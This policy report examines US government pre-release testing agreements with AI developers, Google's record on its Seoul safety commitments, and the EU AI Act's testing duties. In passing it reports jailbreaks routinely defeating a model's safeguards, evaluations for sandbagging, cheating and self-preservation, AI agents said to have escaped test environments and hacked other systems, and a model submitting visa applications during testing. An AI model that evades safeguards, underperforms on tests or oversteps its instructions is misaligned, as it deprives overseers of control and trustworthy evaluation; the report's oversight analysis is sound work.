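Britain's safety clause is not a standard part of Google's agreements with governments. In the agreement that Google and Singapore announced in May 2026, the item closest to safety is the "secure ecosystem", which could easily mean protecting users from scams and attacks without any examination of Google's models. Korea's agreement is better than Singapore's because it names research on safety frameworks and safeguards and involves a safety institute. Unlike Britain's, it has no promise of access to frontier models and no published end date. Korea could ask for both without changing the rest of the agreement.

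## The United States government's testing agreements with AI companies

The United States has had agreements with AI companies since August 2024, mainly about testing models. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Google DeepMind signed in May 2026, about a week after its agreement with Korea. American testers get access to models before release, often with the safeguards off, though no federal law requires companies to provide this access.

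### The agreements of August 2024

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute signed a separate memorandum with each company, under which it would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

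This list is short but clear enough for outsiders to notice a breach, such as a developer releasing a major model without first giving the institute access. Developers still had some discretion, because the announcement does not define "major" or set a minimum time for testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding.

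The government already had a narrower compulsory power under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that developers would have to start sending the government their safety test results. Officials could use the Act to read what a developer had found, but not to test the model themselves.

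The companies also had a reason to volunteer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. The state's governor vetoed that bill a month later.

### The first published tests

The American and British institutes soon used this access to jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their first findings before the release. They described the testing time only as "a limited period" and did not publish the number of days.

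The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then known, describes how staff tested the model. They first ran a small set of practice tasks, read the model's attempts and fixed any faults in their own prompts and software that had held it back. Then they ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran the command it chose on an isolated computer, returned the output and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps.

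| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 79% | 90% |
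| o1 | Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 46% | 46% |

Some of these differences are tiny. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges on the American hacking test, and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 model solved 18, where a challenge counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. With so few challenges, the standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points, so its lead was suggestive but not conclusive.

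The British scores also depended on the testers' methods. In the Claude report, the best result on apprentice-level tasks was 36 per cent. The comparison models in the o1 report were the same four, but the best score among them was 46 per cent, presumably because the testers had changed their agent software or the number of attempts.

The American institute also gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of them. But when the testers let it use specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing it only without the software would have understated the risk. The British institute kept its biology findings private.

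The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them got past Claude's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the British testers added jailbreaks of their own and could routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was probably defensible in 2024 because other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses and the models were much less capable than today's. But the release also shows that early access let the institutes warn a developer, not stop a release.

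OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers wrote software to work around these faults, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in the o1 report that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher. Few private testers could call on specialists like those from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, who read the records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

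In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe to release. They had examined a few areas for a short time, and had spent much less than it would cost to pay people to do the same tasks. Users with more time would probably get better results from the model.

### From safety institute to CAISI

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting that the order required. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect. Later that year the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

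NIST's announcements show the change of aims. In 2024, NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not contain the word "safety". It describes CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI, and lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' benefits.

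The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar shift across federal policy from safety (such as aligning AI with human values) towards security (such as protecting AI from cyberattacks). The tests themselves may have changed less than the vocabulary, since the old institute also concentrated on hacking and biology. The shift could matter more for risks that are harder to describe as national security, such as a model that misleads the company running it.

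### The agreements of May 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the new agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and do other research with the companies. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements.

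ZDNet Korea reported that Microsoft made its agreement with the British institute in the same month. A developer can therefore make similar arrangements with two governments at once, at least when the governments are close allies and both have experienced testers.

NIST writes that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. This describes a practice that may not be an obligation, so Google may not have to supply such a version of every new Gemini model. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. Classified testing is useful for weapons risks because testers can compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer is not allowed to see.

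By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST does not report how many were done before release, and no newer count seems to be public. Korea's total of 42 includes no tests before release.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that creates a second voluntary route for testing, for models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

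The government could therefore see a model some time before the public does, because trusted partners usually get access before the public release. But the order covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but not carry out a cyber attack, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

CAISI has a modest role in the new system. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department advises through NIST. The law firm DWT (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would be sensible, since companies would otherwise have to go through two sets of tests.

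The order does not make testing compulsory. Under its terms, the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. An earlier draft had a 90-day review period, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

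The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the framework, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but the need to hide the rules for taking part is less clear.

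### CAISI since the summer

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, less than the 23.2 billion won (about $16 million) in the Korean lawmaker's comparison. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could influence the center's findings, while others think a closer connection to the president could bring it more money and attention.

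CAISI has also stopped publishing its research on how models perform. It still published its GLM-5.2 results in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements never guaranteed publication.

CAISI has continued to publish on testing methods. On 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and by then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Korea's institute could use such a guide without an agreement, but would not learn from it how Gemini performs.

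In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His officials have not explained how they will monitor it.

In October a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If its 120-day clock started in mid-October, it will run out in about mid-February 2027. The task force's first action was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The instruction sounds less optional than the pact, but it concerns incident reporting, and developers still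 do not have to submit models for testing before release.

### Is voluntary access good enough?

Critics of these arrangements worry that a developer could stop sharing models at any time, or share them too late or in too weak a version for useful tests. CAISI could complain but could not force the company to do better. The Congressional Research Service sees similar gaps in the June order, since major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the public should not have to accept AI's outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

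A company might have understandable reasons not to participate. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what developers get in return for giving the government early access. Participation could also lead to more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and storing those details makes a government a more attractive target for spies.

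Defenders of voluntary access reply that it came sooner and went deeper than anything the law had secured. They are right about the timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to early testing in 2024 and Congress has still not required it. One 2025 bill would require certain models to be evaluated before release, and a 2026 draft includes security testing. California passed a law on frontier models in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not give officials a right to test unreleased models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond California.

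They are mostly right about depth too. The compulsory reports of 2024 gave officials the companies' own results, whereas under the voluntary agreements American testers have used unreleased models and models without safeguards. The voluntary agreements also lasted longer, because a new president could cancel the reporting requirement on his first day. This comparison is a little unfair to compulsory rules, since Congress could have made the requirement a law, which no president could cancel alone.

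No company is known to have left its agreement with CAISI. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, comparable American organisations still received the model. This is unsurprising, because American developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models only ten days after the June order. Before the framework was final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

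The good record of the American agreements is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a voluntary promise to give South Korea access, since breaking that promise would harm the company much less than breaking one made to the United States.

The critics have a better case on terms and timing. The review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30, and industry leaders reportedly helped delay the signing. Companies can also lobby against laws, but a law could at least set a minimum testing period. Currently, the developer chooses the launch date, and the testers have only the time left before it. In 2024, both institutes wrote that they could have reached firmer conclusions with more time.

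The effect of the tests is also hard to judge. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. In 2025, Anthropic described fixing weaknesses that American and British testers had found in its safeguards, which is good evidence that private feedback can work. But without published results, outsiders cannot tell how often companies ignore that feedback.

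Most of the known disruption since 2025 has come from the government. The companies kept their agreements, while the government renegotiated them, renamed the testing body twice, lost two directors and stopped publishing results. A legal right to test models would not have prevented much of that. A modest law could still help if it required every frontier developer to give the access that these five already give, set a minimum testing period and made CAISI publish a summary after each release. The five would have to change little, and developers that have not signed could no longer avoid testing. Congress would also have to fund CAISI's extra work.

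## How Google kept an earlier voluntary promise, and what European law requires of it

Google DeepMind ties its work with Korea's institute to the promises Google made in Seoul in 2024, so Google's record on those promises is some evidence of how far Korea can rely on a voluntary promise from the company. In 2025 Google was late and evasive about the testing of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has published much more since then, probably partly because European law has required it since August 2025 to assess and document its most capable models.

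### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published nothing about safety tests. Within days it opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, TIME reported. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would report them in a model card (a developer's short document on how it built and tested a model) once the experimental stage ended.

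This was a weak excuse, since a label does not change how many people can misuse a model. The "Preview" and "Experimental" labels also referred to the same model. In a footnote to the May revision of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, Google renamed the version it had been calling "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". The card that Google eventually published for the "Preview" therefore described the model that people had been using since March.

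Fortune asked Google in early April whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. A spokesperson mentioned internal tests before release but did not answer the question, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card did not mention outside testers. Google promised in the card to publish a detailed technical report later, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

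On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added 17 pages of evaluation results. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI found no names in the longer technical report that followed in late June either.

### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 members of both houses of parliament, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

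The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and the dates of those tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson said, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company also told TIME that it had given the model to three private testing organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. The spokesperson's statement was accurate, but a reader would easily have assumed that UK AISI tested the model before the launch. Google does not appear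 to have published when UK AISI received it.

OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool in February 2025, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Which promise Google broke

The Seoul commitments do not promise any government access to a model before release, though much of the anger was about the British institute getting the model late. Four developers had separately agreed to provide such access at Bletchley in 2023, Computer Weekly reported. The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google said it had done. Its wording on outside evaluations is loose enough that Google did not break it by giving the institute access late, though the delay made the British tests much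 less useful.

Whether the slow reporting broke the promise is less clear. Signatories promised to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do, but set no deadline. A few weeks' delay is defensible in principle, because requiring a full report on launch day could lead staff to rush the tests. But if Google had finished its tests before the launch, it could have posted a one-page summary the same day. The delay made people wonder how thorough the tests had been.

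Google had made a more demanding promise at the White House in 2023, when it agreed to publish a report, including the results of adversarial testing, for every major public release that was more powerful than existing models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in April 2025 that Google had broken both sets of commitments. Google did violate the spirit of both, and it would have more trouble arguing that it kept the White House promise, because that promise ties the report to the release.

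Of its Seoul promises, Google most clearly broke commitment VIII, which was to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess its models' risks. Google left a direct question about the British institute unanswered for more than four months, until 60 parliamentarians had signed a letter. Google could argue that the clause sets no date and requires only a general description of its process, but a description is not much use if readers cannot tell from it whether governments take part. PauseAI also concluded that Google had explicitly violated the commitment. Google largely repaired the breach in August by answering TIME, though it gave the answer to a journalist instead of publishing it in a safety report.

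Outsiders could identify this breach because Google had promised a specific piece of information. They would find it much harder to show that Google had broken its promise to work with Korea's institute "on research and best practices", since a single meeting might count as keeping it.

### What Google has published with its newer models

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model launched in November 2025. It published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the same month. The report also summarises what outside testers found, which was an improvement.

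Outside experts on chemical and biological weapons worked through attack scenarios with the model. They found that it could save time for technically trained users but gave untrained ones minimal help and sometimes made them less effective. A separate evaluation of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. Google wrote that these findings matched its own and informed its decision that the model had not reached a critical capability level.

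The report does not name the testers. Google DeepMind (2025) named some of its outside testers in a separate post, but readers cannot tell which tester made which finding, so they do not know whom to ask about it. A writer on the blog thezvi pointed out that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. The outside testers also used an earlier version of the model. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, but readers cannot check that judgment.

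| Model | Date of card or report | Safety results | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April to June 2025 | Brief card, then 17 pages, then a technical report | Mentioned from 28 April, testers unnamed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card and separate report | Findings summarised, testers unnamed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Card with results for five risk areas | Not mentioned |
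| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Card relying mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Card and a report of over 90 pages | Sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation |

The two cards from the first half of 2026 were a step back. Google DeepMind reported a full internal evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found that the model had improved at hacking. The model also beat a human expert's solution on one AI research task, cutting a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with the expert's 94. An outsider should check results like these, but the card does not mention outside tests of the new model and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details.

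Three weeks after the Seoul signing, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) covered severe risks in three short paragraphs. The company argued that the model was no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro and so needed additional tests only for hacking. Google's own framework allows this, and it may well have been reasonable, but the model card again mentions nobody outside the company.

Both cards are also nearly useless for judging safety in Korean. Each gives a single figure for "multilingual safety", which combines several languages and shows only the change from an earlier model. A model could become less safe in Korean and safer in Spanish without changing that figure. Sharing the separate Korean result with Korea's institute would be an easy first contribution to the joint research on safeguards, and Google could do it without giving the institute access to any model.

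Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more substantial. Google added sections on whether the model notices tests and deliberately underperforms, and on whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google also assessed how much the model speeds up AI research, and found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but with "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

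It is less clear what Google has published on the models that followed. Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a limited release in late October (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has no entry for Carbon or for Gemini 4 Neon, which was released on 18 November. The list may be behind, since its newest entry is from 5 November. But the gap is surprising after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because adding an entry is easy.

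### How Google scores in comparative studies

Several groups have scored AI companies on their safety promises, and Google usually comes out around the middle. None of the studies is a direct audit of the Seoul commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the 2023 promises into a detailed checklist and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

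SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. In July 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Anthropic, which scored highest, 35 per cent. SaferAI judged the frameworks by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected. The scores rate written policies, which can differ from what staff do. Google has revised its framework twice since.

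The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gives companies overall grades in its AI Safety Index. Its researchers collect evidence on about 35 indicators, and a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. Google DeepMind rose from C− in July 2025 to C in December, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which both got C+. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so Google got no credit for its later Gemini 3 Pro report.

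One indicator in that index, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), shows how much detail is possible. Its entry for Anthropic names the British institute as a tester, gives the date the institute received an early version of the model (22 September 2025), and lists what the institute looked for, including signs that the model tried to preserve itself or noticed that it was being tested. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason for Google to withhold such basic facts, at least if the tester agrees.

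Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 gave Google 41 points out of 100, the average for the 13 companies it covered. The score is weaker evidence on safety because most of the points concern other things. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler.

All these studies depend mostly on public information, so they miss what a company does in private. For example, a reviewer looking at Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 would have found no evidence of British government testing, although Google later said that the institute had received the model. The scores are better evidence of openness than of safety, but commitment VIII was mostly about openness.

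### What the EU AI Act and its code require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely through the EU because the model is so capable. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Korea's AI Basic Act sets a threshold ten times higher and adds two further conditions. Google's leading models are almost certainly above the EU threshold.

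Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document those tests. The developer must also reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not itself require outside testers.

The code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign, though he worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused.

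Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the European market. The report must describe the evaluations and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one at once. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 16 working days after the release, so it would have missed even the extended deadline by one working day. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not have helped either, because under the Act a free release can still count as putting a model on the market.

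The code is also much stricter than the Seoul commitments on outside evaluation. A signatory's own staff must test the model, and so must qualified independent evaluators. The signatory can skip the independent tests only if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. It must give evaluators enough time and access, which can include access to a version of the model with few safeguards. Its report to the AI Office must include the evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows, or justify having used no outside evaluators.

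This may explain some of the change in Google's publications. The Gemini 3 Pro report was the first for a major Gemini model after the Act's duties began, and in it Google used the European code's vocabulary, considering whether outside tests had exposed deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment". However, the parliamentarians' letter was published less than three months before the report, so the change cannot be credited to the law alone.

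The public still sees less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish only summaries of their reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card could therefore leave out outside tests that Google described to the AI Office. Korea's institute has no right to the full reports, although it has published a Korean guide to the code and knows what they should contain. Since Google has to write the reports anyway, sharing parts with Korea would take little extra work.

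### The Commission's powers and their use so far

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine them up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be about $10.5 billion, roughly half a million times the maximum fine for ignoring an order under Korea's AI Basic Act.

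The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. Korea, Britain and the United States have no comparable legal right to test Google's models. But the Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission may learn of a danger only when Europeans are already using the model. Google has until August 2027 to make Gemini 2.5 Pro comply, as do developers of other models that were on the market before August 2025.

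As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers. The first cases will probably involve Google's competitors. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

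Those cases could show how far the law applies to tests inside a company. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest before a model's release, when outside testers could do the most good. Governments would still need voluntary agreements for that stage. No report names Google as a target of an investigation under these powers.
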